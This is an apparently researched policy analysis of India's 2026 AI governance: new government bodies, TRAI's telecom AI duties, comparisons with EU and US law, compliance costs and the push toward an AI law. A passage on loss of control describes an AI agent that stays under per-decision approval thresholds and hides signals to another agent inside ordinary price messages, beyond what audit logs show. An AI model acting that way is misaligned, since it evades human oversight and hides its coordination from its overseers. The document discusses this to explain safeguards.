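| Regulators | TRAI, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board, Reserve Bank, SEBI and others | None |
| Other members | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, National Security Council Secretariat |
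| Functions | Five | Nine |

MeitY's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the AIGEG, his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice chair, and the ministry's secretary convenes it. MeitY therefore holds three of the ten seats, including the two most senior. The Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member.

Having a minister as chair has advantages. Vaishnaw can take a bill to the Cabinet, which a scientific adviser can't do, and other ministries are more likely to send senior people to his meetings. But the AIGEG is supposed to study gaps in regulation, and some of those gaps concern MeitY's own work, such as its subsidies for AI developers. To raise those gaps, officials would have to tell the minister, in a meeting he chairs, that his ministry had missed something.

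The absence of regulators is a bigger change. The AIGEG's first function is to coordinate policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators", yet no regulator has a seat. The group can invite them, and the economic affairs and telecoms departments know their sectors. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank and SEBI value their independence and may prefer to stay out of a group led by a minister. Still, in the bank example, the officials who first learned of the faulty detector would not be present when the government decided whether to warn other sectors. The Home Ministry is also absent, so no member is accountable for police use of facial recognition.

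The first five functions are those of the proposed AIGG, almost word for word, and the sixth is to develop India's overall position on AI governance. The other three are new and concern the economy. The group is to draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI, estimate which jobs and regions it will affect, and prepare ways to help workers move. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* connects this wider role with the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy, which had called for an authority to align AI deployment with labour market conditions. All three new functions mention labour, but the labour ministry has no seat either.

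The AIGEG is also to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on whether the data, skills and legal frameworks are ready and whether workers could adjust. A tool that translates crop advice might be ready to deploy, for example, while software that replaces most of a town's call-centre workers might have to wait. "Defer" is the closest the government has come to an official category for AI that should not go ahead yet. But the criteria do not mention safety or discrimination directly, and the order gives the group no power to make a private company wait.

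### The experts, and what the groups have decided

MeitY also set up the expert committee on the same day. Its six members, listed in MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), are the ministry's secretary (the chair), two professors, and representatives of three industry bodies. The professors are Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The industry bodies are NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India (which NASSCOM founded), and MAIT, which represents hardware makers.

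The drafting committee had suggested a wider range of experts, including specialists in law, public policy and national security. The TPEC has plenty of technical knowledge, and its industry members will know what a rule would cost, but it has no seat for a consumer group, a trade union or anyone who represents people harmed by AI. Awkwardly, the secretary both chairs the committee that gives the advice and convenes the group that receives it. The public radio report *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (News On AIR, 2026) describes the TPEC as purely advisory, with the AIGEG setting the direction.

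Neither body appears to have announced a decision since, though groups of officials often meet without publicity. The best evidence of the AIGEG's plans comes from unnamed officials, who told the press two weeks after it was formed that they expected it to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The framework would cover every company that offers AI services in India. One official argued that rules existed for internet companies but AI posed different challenges.

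This was a striking start, since the drafting committee had proposed the group as part of a plan that needed no separate AI law. A unified framework could still take the form of amendments to the IT Act, and the officials had described only what they expected, not a decision. They also expected the AIGEG to concentrate public money on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months. If so, the group would both steer funding and propose rules, as MeitY already does. MeitY was to take the next formal step on regulation with a consultation paper, which was already late on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

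### A safety institute without powers of entry

Vaishnaw announced the AISI in January 2025. MeitY's committee favours a "hub-and-spoke model" for it, in which a small central office coordinates work at partner institutions. The IndiaAI Mission's safety projects, such as IIT Jodhpur's on machine unlearning, already work this way.

The Mission's safety allocation is about 4 crore rupees (40 million) a year, which limits what the centre can do by itself. If one researcher cost 40 lakh rupees (4 million) a year in salary and overheads, the allocation would pay for ten and leave nothing for the projects. Universities pay many of their own staff, so the institute can do more than this allocation alone would fund. But it would still be hard to test dozens of models regularly on this budget.

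The AISI's access to a model depends on how the developer releases it. The institute can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly without anyone's permission. It can test a closed model, such as a commercial chatbot, through the public service like any other customer. Those tests may show whether the chatbot gives worse medical advice in Tamil than in English. They would not show how the model behaves without its safety filters or what the next version can do, because the developer controls access to both.

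Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, so an institute can get access without legal powers. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and it has less reason to sign one with an institute that has little to offer. From early on, the British institute had a much larger budget than the Indian institute and a large technical staff. To judge the Indian institute, outsiders would need to see which models it has tested, on what terms, and what the developers changed as a result.

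### TRAI turns the sutras into duties

The most detailed attempt to apply the guidelines comes from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which had earlier proposed something much stronger. The telecoms department asked TRAI for advice on AI in June 2019, and TRAI (2023) published its recommendations in July 2023. According to Legal 500, a guide to law firms, TRAI proposed a framework for all sectors, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. An independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, would oversee the framework. TRAI's chairman later said the government was reviewing the proposal (*TRAI’s AI recommendations under government review*).

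On 30 October 2026 TRAI instead published draft guidelines for the use of AI in telecoms networks and services. It wants to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the India AI Governance Guidelines in the sector, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Rai (2026) says in *TRAI & AI* that the draft is based on the seven sutras.

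The sutras tell operators to be accountable and keep humans in control. The draft tells them how. The main duties are these:

- The company's board must approve an AI policy, and the company must classify its AI systems by risk (Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*).
- Each operator must set up an internal committee on AI. This would apply to Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea, the big private networks (Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*).
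- AI systems need approval before use, and operators must report incidents of critical or high severity (EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026)).
- Operators answer directly for anything that goes wrong with their AI, including AI they buy from vendors (Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026)).

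Suppose an operator buys software that saves power by switching off idle phone masts. One night the software underestimates demand and switches off the masts around a hospital, and emergency calls fail. Under the draft, the operator should already have classed the software as high-risk and approved it before use, and its engineers should be able to override it. The operator would have to report the failure to TRAI and could not escape responsibility by blaming the vendor.

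TRAI has not yet specified how quickly operators must report. The deadline matters because a report within hours could let TRAI warn other operators that use the same software, while a report a month later would mostly serve as a record.

TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had prepared the industry for much of this in September. He told operators to assess risks, log decisions and test models before deployment. He also asked whether they could quickly override a wrong decision and keep services running if an AI system became unavailable, as The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports. Unlike most of the sutras, these are practical questions that an inspector could put to a company.

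TRAI's draft treats accountability differently from the guidelines it implements. MeitY's committee favours graded liability, but TRAI puts responsibility on the operator, which can still sue its vendor. The Reserve Bank's committee and SEBI assign responsibility in much the same way in finance. Regulators probably prefer this because they have much more power over an operator or a bank than over a foreign software company.

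The draft's legal force is less certain. TRAI calls the document guidelines, whereas its rules against spam calls are regulations. TRAI can demand information from operators under its 1997 Act, but the telecoms department grants the authorisations they need to operate. Unless the final text ties these duties to a regulation, a direction or the operators' authorisations, they may turn out to be only recommendations. TRAI first asked for comments by 27 November, then extended the deadline. Its website still listed the consultation as open on 5 December.

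TRAI can also deal with AI through regulations it already has, such as its 2018 spam rules. In March 2026 it proposed another round of amendments to them, partly because the main operators had begun using AI to detect spam (Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI releases draft Telecom Commercial Communication Preference Third Amendment Regulations 2026* (2026)). The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which already has a standard for rating fairness, is working on one for robustness, according to BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards*.

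### What the financial regulators have done

Finance was ahead of telecoms. SEBI has required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report their use of AI since 2019, well before anyone proposed a national incident database. In June 2025 it consulted on broader guidelines for the securities market, under which firms would put senior managers in charge of AI, test systems outside live trading first, and tell clients when AI affects them. It proposed lighter rules for AI that a firm uses only internally.

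The Reserve Bank has also worked through reports and drafts. In August 2024 it published draft principles for the models that lenders use to make credit decisions, including models they buy. Lenders would need a board-approved policy and would have to validate each model before using it. The FREE-AI report followed a year later.

The Reserve Bank's general powers over banks' technology are better evidence of what it can do. In April 2024 it stopped Kotak Mahindra Bank, one of India's largest private banks, from taking on new customers online and issuing new credit cards, because of serious deficiencies in the bank's IT systems. The restrictions lasted until February 2025. That case did not concern AI, but the Reserve Bank could do the same to a bank that kept using an AI model it couldn't control.

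### Is an executive order enough?

Defenders of the AIGEG are right that a coordinating group doesn't need a statute. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* presents the group as a way to make policy coherent and deal faster with problems that cross sectors. If the telecoms department and the finance ministry disagree about liability for AI, senior officials can settle it in a meeting without the power to fine anyone. NITI Aayog, which was created by a Cabinet resolution rather than a statute, has shaped national policy since 2015.

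An executive order can also be a first step towards a statutory regulator, as it was for SEBI. The government created SEBI in 1988 without statutory powers, and Parliament passed the SEBI Act only in 1992. Today it can inspect firms, fine them and ban them from the market. Its history supports both sides of the argument, since the government got a regulator working quickly but then found that the regulator needed a law to be effective.

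The objection is stronger when the group needs information that companies would rather withhold. The AIGEG can ask the Reserve Bank what went wrong at a bank, and the Reserve Bank can find out. But if a recruitment company's software rejects women more often than men, neither the AIGEG nor the AISI has a regulator to ask. Either could write to the company, but the company could decline to answer.

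The objection is also strong on independence. MeitY's order cites no statute, and the minister who chairs the group approved the order. He or a successor could change the group's members or close it with another order. A statute would not guarantee independence, because the government could still choose who runs a statutory authority and how much money it gets. However, a statute could give the members fixed terms and require them to publish their findings, and the ministry could not remove those protections alone. Lacking them hardly matters for routine coordination, but it would matter if the group had to report that a model the ministry had paid for was unsafe.

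So the reply works for banks, markets and, if TRAI follows through, phone networks. Elsewhere, its value depends on whether there is a regulator to act.

| Area | Who could act now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Private hiring | Labour and disability authorities, under their own statutes | A body that can audit recruitment software |
| State welfare | Courts and the state's own grievance officers | Any outside regulator |
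| Policing | Courts and state governments | Any outside regulator |
| Tutoring apps | Consumer authorities, if the advertising misleads | A regulator for what the app does; the University Grants Commission covers only higher education |
| Healthcare | The drugs regulator, for software that counts as a medical device | Clear supervision of other health AI, such as wellness chatbots |
| General chatbots | MeitY, if the company is an intermediary | A settled answer on whether it is one |

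Some regulators work across sectors. The Competition Commission can act against a dominant AI company, and the Data Protection Board will be able to act against misuse of personal data once its powers take effect. Neither would normally deal with the case of a job applicant whom a model rejected unfairly, if the data it used was properly obtained.

Healthcare is the most surprising entry, given how often the committee mentions it. The committee's illustrative list of regulators includes the Indian Council of Medical Research, which mainly funds and guides research, and the National Health Authority, which runs public health insurance and digital health records. The list omits the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, which licenses medical devices, including diagnostic software. That organisation could act against the X-ray tool that missed tuberculosis in the earlier example, but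 a hospital that ignored its warnings would be a matter for the state's health authorities, whose powers and resources vary widely.

After its legal review, the AIGEG could recommend a regulator for hiring software or an independent check on welfare algorithms. Only Parliament or a state legislature could create either one with the power to demand a company's or department's records.

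## Would a binding law cost India growth? The comparison with the EU and the US

A law that let officials demand records from employers and software companies would close some of those gaps, but companies would have to pay to keep them. Defenders of the guidelines fear that such costs would slow AI adoption. MeitY's committee wants to avoid "burdensome regulations during the nascent stage" of the industry. Critics answer that people buy more of a product when they trust it and know who pays if it fails. The committee partly agrees, warning that without trust "innovation and adoption will stagnate".

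Both sides point abroad. The EU has a binding AI law and the US has no general one, though both changed course in 2026.

### The EU's AI Act after its first revision

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, says older laws give people some protection but are "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". MeitY's committee considered much the same question and reached the opposite conclusion for India.

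The Act has four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High.** Systems that affect people's safety or rights, such as software for sorting CVs or scoring borrowers, must meet detailed requirements.
- **Limited.** Companies must be open about some uses, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
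- **Minimal.** Everything else, such as a spam filter, has no new duties.

The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Indian law was least clear about the company behind the tool in the earlier sexual deepfake example, whereas the EU now makes offering such a tool illegal in itself.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for safety, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine any of these developers until August 2026.

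Fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the limit is 15 million euros or 3%. A company with a turnover of 1 billion euros could pay up to 70 million euros for a banned practice. For small companies, the limit is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is lower.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for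 high-risk systems.

The Omnibus also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. But the main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, are unchanged (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of these systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

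The EU set a date for duties before companies had the standards that would show them how to comply. Defenders of India's guidelines can cite the delay as proof that Europe legislated too early, but it is better evidence that the EU took these steps in the wrong order. India could pass a binding law and avoid that mistake by publishing the standards first.

### The US has state laws and a fight over them

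The US Congress has not passed a general AI law. The narrower Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a complaint. Otherwise, companies mostly face older civil rights and consumer protection laws and a growing number of state laws on AI.

California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the largest developers must publish how they manage safety risks, tell the state about serious incidents and protect staff who speak up. A single violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. New York's law on such models takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

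Colorado tried an approach closer to the EU's. Its 2024 law would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination by high-risk systems. Industry objected, the state delayed the law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the suit, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. On 14 May, Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). The court case continues, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended, though the state was still preparing rules for the January start.

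The White House wants one light national standard instead of many state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to override them.

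A draft bill from one Republican and one Democrat would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had not passed an override by late October. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

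### The model that disappeared overnight

In July 2026, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, cited the US as a sign that opinion on AI regulation had shifted. Krishnan said the US had been the loudest opponent of it, but "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models" (quoted in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)).

This probably referred to an order of 12 June, in which the US government used its export-control powers to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American firms regain access (South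 China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)). It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

So the restrictions had ended almost three weeks before Krishnan spoke. Krishnan was still right that a government hostile to AI rules had intervened when it saw a security threat. But the order was very different from the law Indian critics want, since it gave no rights to anyone harmed by AI and set no published test that a developer could meet. Anthropic objected to the order and called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

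The episode also complicates the argument about growth, because the US has no general AI law, yet companies lost access within hours to the two models they had built products on. Indian companies are exposed to such orders too. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT companies, has agreed with Anthropic to give 50,000 employees access to Claude models. An Indian AI law would not protect Indian companies from a decision made in Washington, but it could prevent equally sudden decisions in New Delhi, such as the permission requirement of March 2024.

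### The three systems compared

| | India | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidelines not binding; older statutes and the 2026 content rules are | Binding in all member states, in stages until August 2028 | No general federal law; binding state laws |
| What triggers a duty | Breaking an existing law; hosting or making synthetic content | The risk of the use, or the power of the model | Depends on the state: a developer's size in California, a decision about a person in Colorado |
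| Who enforces | Police, courts, sectoral regulators; MeitY for platforms | National authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | Mainly state attorneys general; private lawsuits under older laws |
| Highest penalty | None in the guidelines; varies by statute | 35 million euros or 7% of turnover | Varies; $1 million per violation under California's law on advanced models |
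| Remedy for the injured | Complaints and lawsuits under older laws | Complaint to an authority; an explanation of some high-risk decisions | Lawsuits under older laws; correction and human review in Colorado |
| Most capable models | No special duties | Safety tests, security and incident reports | Published safety plans and incident reports in some states; possible export controls |

The EU's lead is smallest on remedies. Someone harmed by a high-risk system can complain to an authority, but the AI Act does not provide compensation, so they have to sue under another law, as in India.

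### Selling software that screens job applicants

Suppose a company in Bengaluru has built software that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. The company tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The software recommends 200 of the men and 120 of the women, so it recommends women at 60% of the rate for men.

In India the company could start selling the next day. It must not mislead customers in its advertising, and it has to follow data protection law, most of which takes effect in May 2027. But no law requires it to run the test, show anyone the result or register the product. The guidelines recommend a transparency report and a channel for complaints. India's wage law bans employers from discriminating by sex in recruitment, but a rejected woman would not see how other applicants fared.

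In the EU, the company could not use emotion recognition in its product, and existing privacy law already limits fully automated decisions. From December 2027 it would also have to do the following before a sale:

1. Identify the risks, including discrimination, and reduce them.
2. Check the training and test data for bias.
3. Document the system, build in automatic logs, and let a recruiter overrule its recommendations.
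4. Give employers instructions that describe its accuracy and limits.
5. Set up a quality management system, assess the product against the Act, sign a declaration that it complies, and enter it in an EU database.

The company would do the assessment itself, since the Act doesn't require an outside inspector for hiring software. The Act also doesn't set a maximum gap between men and women, but the company would have to look for the 60% figure, try to fix the cause and keep records that an authority could demand. An employer that adapted a general chatbot to rank CVs would still have these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that a firm that turns a system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's maker.

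In the US, no federal agency has to approve the software. Federal civil rights law bans hiring practices that disadvantage women without a good business reason, and regulators have long treated it as a warning sign when one group's success rate is below 80% of the best group's. The 60% result would therefore alarm an American employer's lawyers. The software company might be liable too. In 2024, a federal judge let applicants suing Workday, which sells hiring software, pursue their claim that it had acted as the employers' agent.

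State and city rules also apply. Illinois has had a law on AI in employment since January 2026, and New York City requires an independent bias audit every year. From January 2027 the company would have to give customers in Colorado documents on the software's intended uses, limits and known risks. An employer there would have to tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where "commercially reasonable". Rejected applicants can't sue under the Colorado law, and until the end of 2029 companies get a chance to fix violations before the state penalises them. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, though many systems may fall outside them (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*).

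A company that sells in India, the EU and the US has to comply with EU law whether or not India passes its own, so a similar Indian law would add little to its costs. The law would add more to the costs of a company that sells only in India, and nobody currently has to test that company's product.

### What compliance costs

The European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at 23,850 to 40,400 euros for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Song Tae-seop (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, puts the cost at about 29,300 euros per system per year. A 2021 study for the Commission found almost the same extra cost for a system that cost 170,000 euros to develop, about 17% of the development cost.

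Such costs hurt small companies most, because much of the work is the same however many copies a company sells. A cost of 29,300 euros a year comes to 1,465 euros per customer for a company with 20 customers, but less than 15 euros for one with 2,000. The estimate therefore supports the committee's worry about startups more than a worry about the whole economy. It is also a reason to exempt small companies from some paperwork, or to have the state pay for tests, rather than to have no law.

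Economists made these estimates before any company had complied with the high-risk duties. The estimates can overstate the law's cost by including testing and record-keeping that a careful company would do anyway. They can also understate it by leaving out products that companies launch late or never build. A figure for cost alone also doesn't count the people whom a test would have saved from wrongful rejection.

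Colorado did not publish an estimate of what its duties would cost. The US Chamber of Commerce complained about this in October 2026 and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber lobbies for business and would probably have opposed strict rules anyway, but a government that wants to impose duties should be able to give a rough estimate of their cost.

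### Does regulation slow growth?

No study can yet measure how the EU's high-risk duties affect growth, because those duties haven't taken effect. The nearest evidence concerns the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that investment in young European technology companies fell compared with investment in American ones.

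This is the defenders' best evidence, because it shows that a broad law can discourage small developers. But both studies cover only the first few years, and some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that users would not have agreed to share. The GDPR also applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, while the AI Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. An Indian law aimed at hiring, credit and welfare would affect far fewer companies than the GDPR did.

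The American lead in AI is limited evidence that a binding law would cost India growth. The US has no general AI law and has the most successful AI companies, but it also has more venture capital, more computing power and a large market. India has had no AI law either, and only about a fifth of the financial institutions in the Reserve Bank's 2025 survey were using or developing AI. MeitY's committee blames slow adoption in farming, health and education on poor infrastructure. If the committee is right, avoiding a law won't speed up adoption much.

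The evidence that rules help growth is no better. The Commission says its AI policies "strengthen uptake, investment and innovation", but this is a hope rather than a measured effect. In India, most respondents in the Reserve Bank's more detailed survey wanted a regulatory framework, so many financial firms don't see rules only as a burden. But banks are used to supervision, and a small software company might answer differently.

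### India and the rest of the Global South

India's choice of non-binding guidelines is common among developing countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI policy in 135 countries. It recorded whether each country had a framework in each of 17 policy areas, such as children's rights and human oversight, and whether that framework was binding. In the Global South, 78% of these frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

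Between the first and second editions of the index, the average number of areas that developing countries covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7. But Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out the frameworks in only 45% of cases in the Global South, compared with 55% worldwide. In the foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads a charitable foundation, blames a lack of bargaining power, because governments that depend on foreign models and capital find it hard to impose conditions on their suppliers. India has more leverage than most because its market is large.

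The EU's AI Act explains part of the gap between rich and poor countries. It accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a country's protection became enforceable, because the index counts it separately in 21 member states and up to ten policy areas. Of the other 25 cases, 16 were in the Global North and nine in the Global South. The index also counts the Act as binding, although its duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

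Some developing countries have gone further than India. Peru has a binding decree that bans manipulative uses of AI and protects children and other vulnerable groups. Ethiopia's data protection law lets people contest decisions made entirely by machines. These examples show that developing countries can pass such rules, but the index doesn't measure growth, so it can't show whether the rules slow it.

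The data stop in September 2025, before India published its guidelines, which would have added to the non-binding majority. The study also lists India among 35 countries with credible evidence that the government had used AI in ways that posed unacceptable risks to rights or democracy. The list also includes France, Germany and the US, so binding laws don't guarantee that a state will behave well.

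### Is India still light-touch?

India still takes a "light-touch" approach to the makers of most AI products. The Bengaluru company needs no assessment, and a developer can release a very powerful model without sending the government a safety plan.

India's 2026 content rules now give a platform two hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a complaint, while the American law allows 48 hours. A startup that hosts users' videos might therefore find India stricter than the US and need staff on duty all night to meet the deadline.

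This weakens the claim that India avoids binding AI rules for the sake of growth, since the government was willing to impose large costs on platforms when it considered the harm serious. MeitY could reply that deepfakes were already causing visible harm, which is when its committee thinks regulators should act. But then the government also needs to look for harm that nobody posts online, such as in rejected job applications.

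### What would settle the question

Better evidence may come soon, because the new laws start at different times in different places. Researchers could compare Colorado with similar states after January 2027. Suppose the share of employers using AI to hire rises from 20% to 24% in Colorado over two years, and from 20% to 27% in the other states. If nothing else explains the difference, the law reduced the increase by three percentage points. Researchers would then need to check whether the software that employers would otherwise have adopted was useful or was the kind that rejects qualified women.

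India can make its own comparison, because its securities and telecoms regulators are both writing AI rules for their sectors that may start on different dates or apply first to large firms. MeitY could ask companies that are covered by the rules and companies that aren't yet covered how much they spent on compliance, what they delayed and whether customers became more willing to buy. It could also ask companies that don't use AI why they don't. If most of them cite poor data, a lack of skilled staff or the price of computing power, a law on hiring software is unlikely to hold them back. If most cite uncertainty about who is liable, the absence of a law may already be slowing India's growth somewhat.

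## Have AI's risks outgrown the guidelines? The government's move towards a law

Whether a law is worthwhile also depends on how much harm it would prevent. MeitY's committee rejected a separate AI law based on its "current assessment of risks", but less than a year later the minister in charge of AI said the risks warranted one. Defenders of the guidelines can argue that the committee planned for this kind of revision, while critics can answer that the assessment was wrong or went out of date almost as soon as the ministry published it.

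### The gravest risks in the guidelines

The committee took advanced AI seriously. It notes in its introduction that some experts expect AI to outperform people in areas such as scientific research within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance. Later in the document, MeitY warns that autonomous AI agents, which can direct their own actions and work with one another, "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". Advanced systems might create "covert protocols" for communicating, or cooperate in ways that worsen security threats, spread disinformation and cause a loss of control. The committee's list of national security risks includes lethal autonomous weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

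The proposed safeguards against loss of control are fairly conventional. People should be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. When a system acts too fast for that, circuit breakers or other built-in limits should constrain it. Critical sectors also need regular testing, audit trails and procedures for reporting problems.

An electricity company might use an AI agent to cut power to parts of a city when supply runs short, and require an engineer to approve any cut that affects more than 50,000 homes. The agent could still cut off ten areas of 40,000 homes each within a minute, because no single decision reaches the limit. A circuit breaker that prevents the total from passing 100,000 homes would stop it after the second area. The audit trail would help engineers find out afterwards why the agent acted. But if the agent had learned to exchange hidden signals with a power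 trader's agent inside ordinary price messages, the log would show only the price messages.

Human review also depends on reviewers checking what AI produces. In July 2026, according to Nadkarni, the Supreme Court set aside the orders of a company-law tribunal and its appeal tribunal because they relied on fake Supreme Court precedents that AI had generated. Neither tribunal caught the error, although both could have looked up the cases.

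The larger gap concerns attackers. The electricity company can put a circuit breaker in its own system, but a criminal who uses a model to break into the company's computers will not add one. The committee relies mainly on defence against such attacks. It wants CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, to help monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. It also wants better detection tools and a secure way to share classified intelligence. These measures make sense, but they place no obligations on a developer whose model makes attacks easier, because the committee chose to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

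### From a tilt towards innovation to a "threshold"

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, used to sound sceptical of legislation. At an event ahead of the February 2026 summit, he said India wanted both rules and new technology, but when the two conflicted, "we consciously tilt towards innovation", as quoted in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. He contrasted India with countries that treat AI safety as a legal challenge, "believing a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

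By June his position had changed. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026), of 10 June, quotes him telling a news agency, "I do think there is a requirement for a new law", because the IT Act dates from 2000, when the world was very different. Unnamed officials had told the press in April that they expected the AIGEG to push for a legal framework, so he may have been stating publicly what some in the government already thought.

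S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, took the same position on 3 July at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," he said, according to The Pioneer. He said his officials could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when it would come out. On 9 July he said the government would begin consulting stakeholders and drafting, Nadkarni reports. Ten days later he warned that the work "will take some time," according to Prokerala.

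On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) took its headline from his call for regulation. According to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), he said "I'll request the department to come out with" the paper. This wording is less firm than the deadline and suggests that officials may not have had a draft ready.

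He made his strongest statement on 23 October. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" and that India should now come up with a law. But the consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks", and he gave no date.

On 6 December, about four weeks after the original deadline, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason. The newspaper connected the delay with "global concerns over AI and encryption". Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

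### The reasons officials gave

EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) points out that Vaishnaw did not say in his 23 October speech what had prompted the change. In the previous months, he and Krishnan had mentioned several concerns, most of which the committee already knew about in 2025.

| Concern | Who raised it | Treatment in the guidelines | What had changed |
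|---|---|---|---|
| The age of the IT Act | Vaishnaw, June | A call for amendments | Very little |
| Deepfakes | Vaishnaw, October | A "growing menace" that needed immediate action | More convincing fakes, but also binding rules |
| Psychological harm | Vaishnaw, October | Mainly harm to children from recommendation engines | Concern about users in general |
| Cyberattacks | Krishnan, July; Vaishnaw, October | A national security risk | Models that are much better at hacking |
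| Advanced models | MeitY, December, to explain the delay | Agents and loss of control | More capable models |

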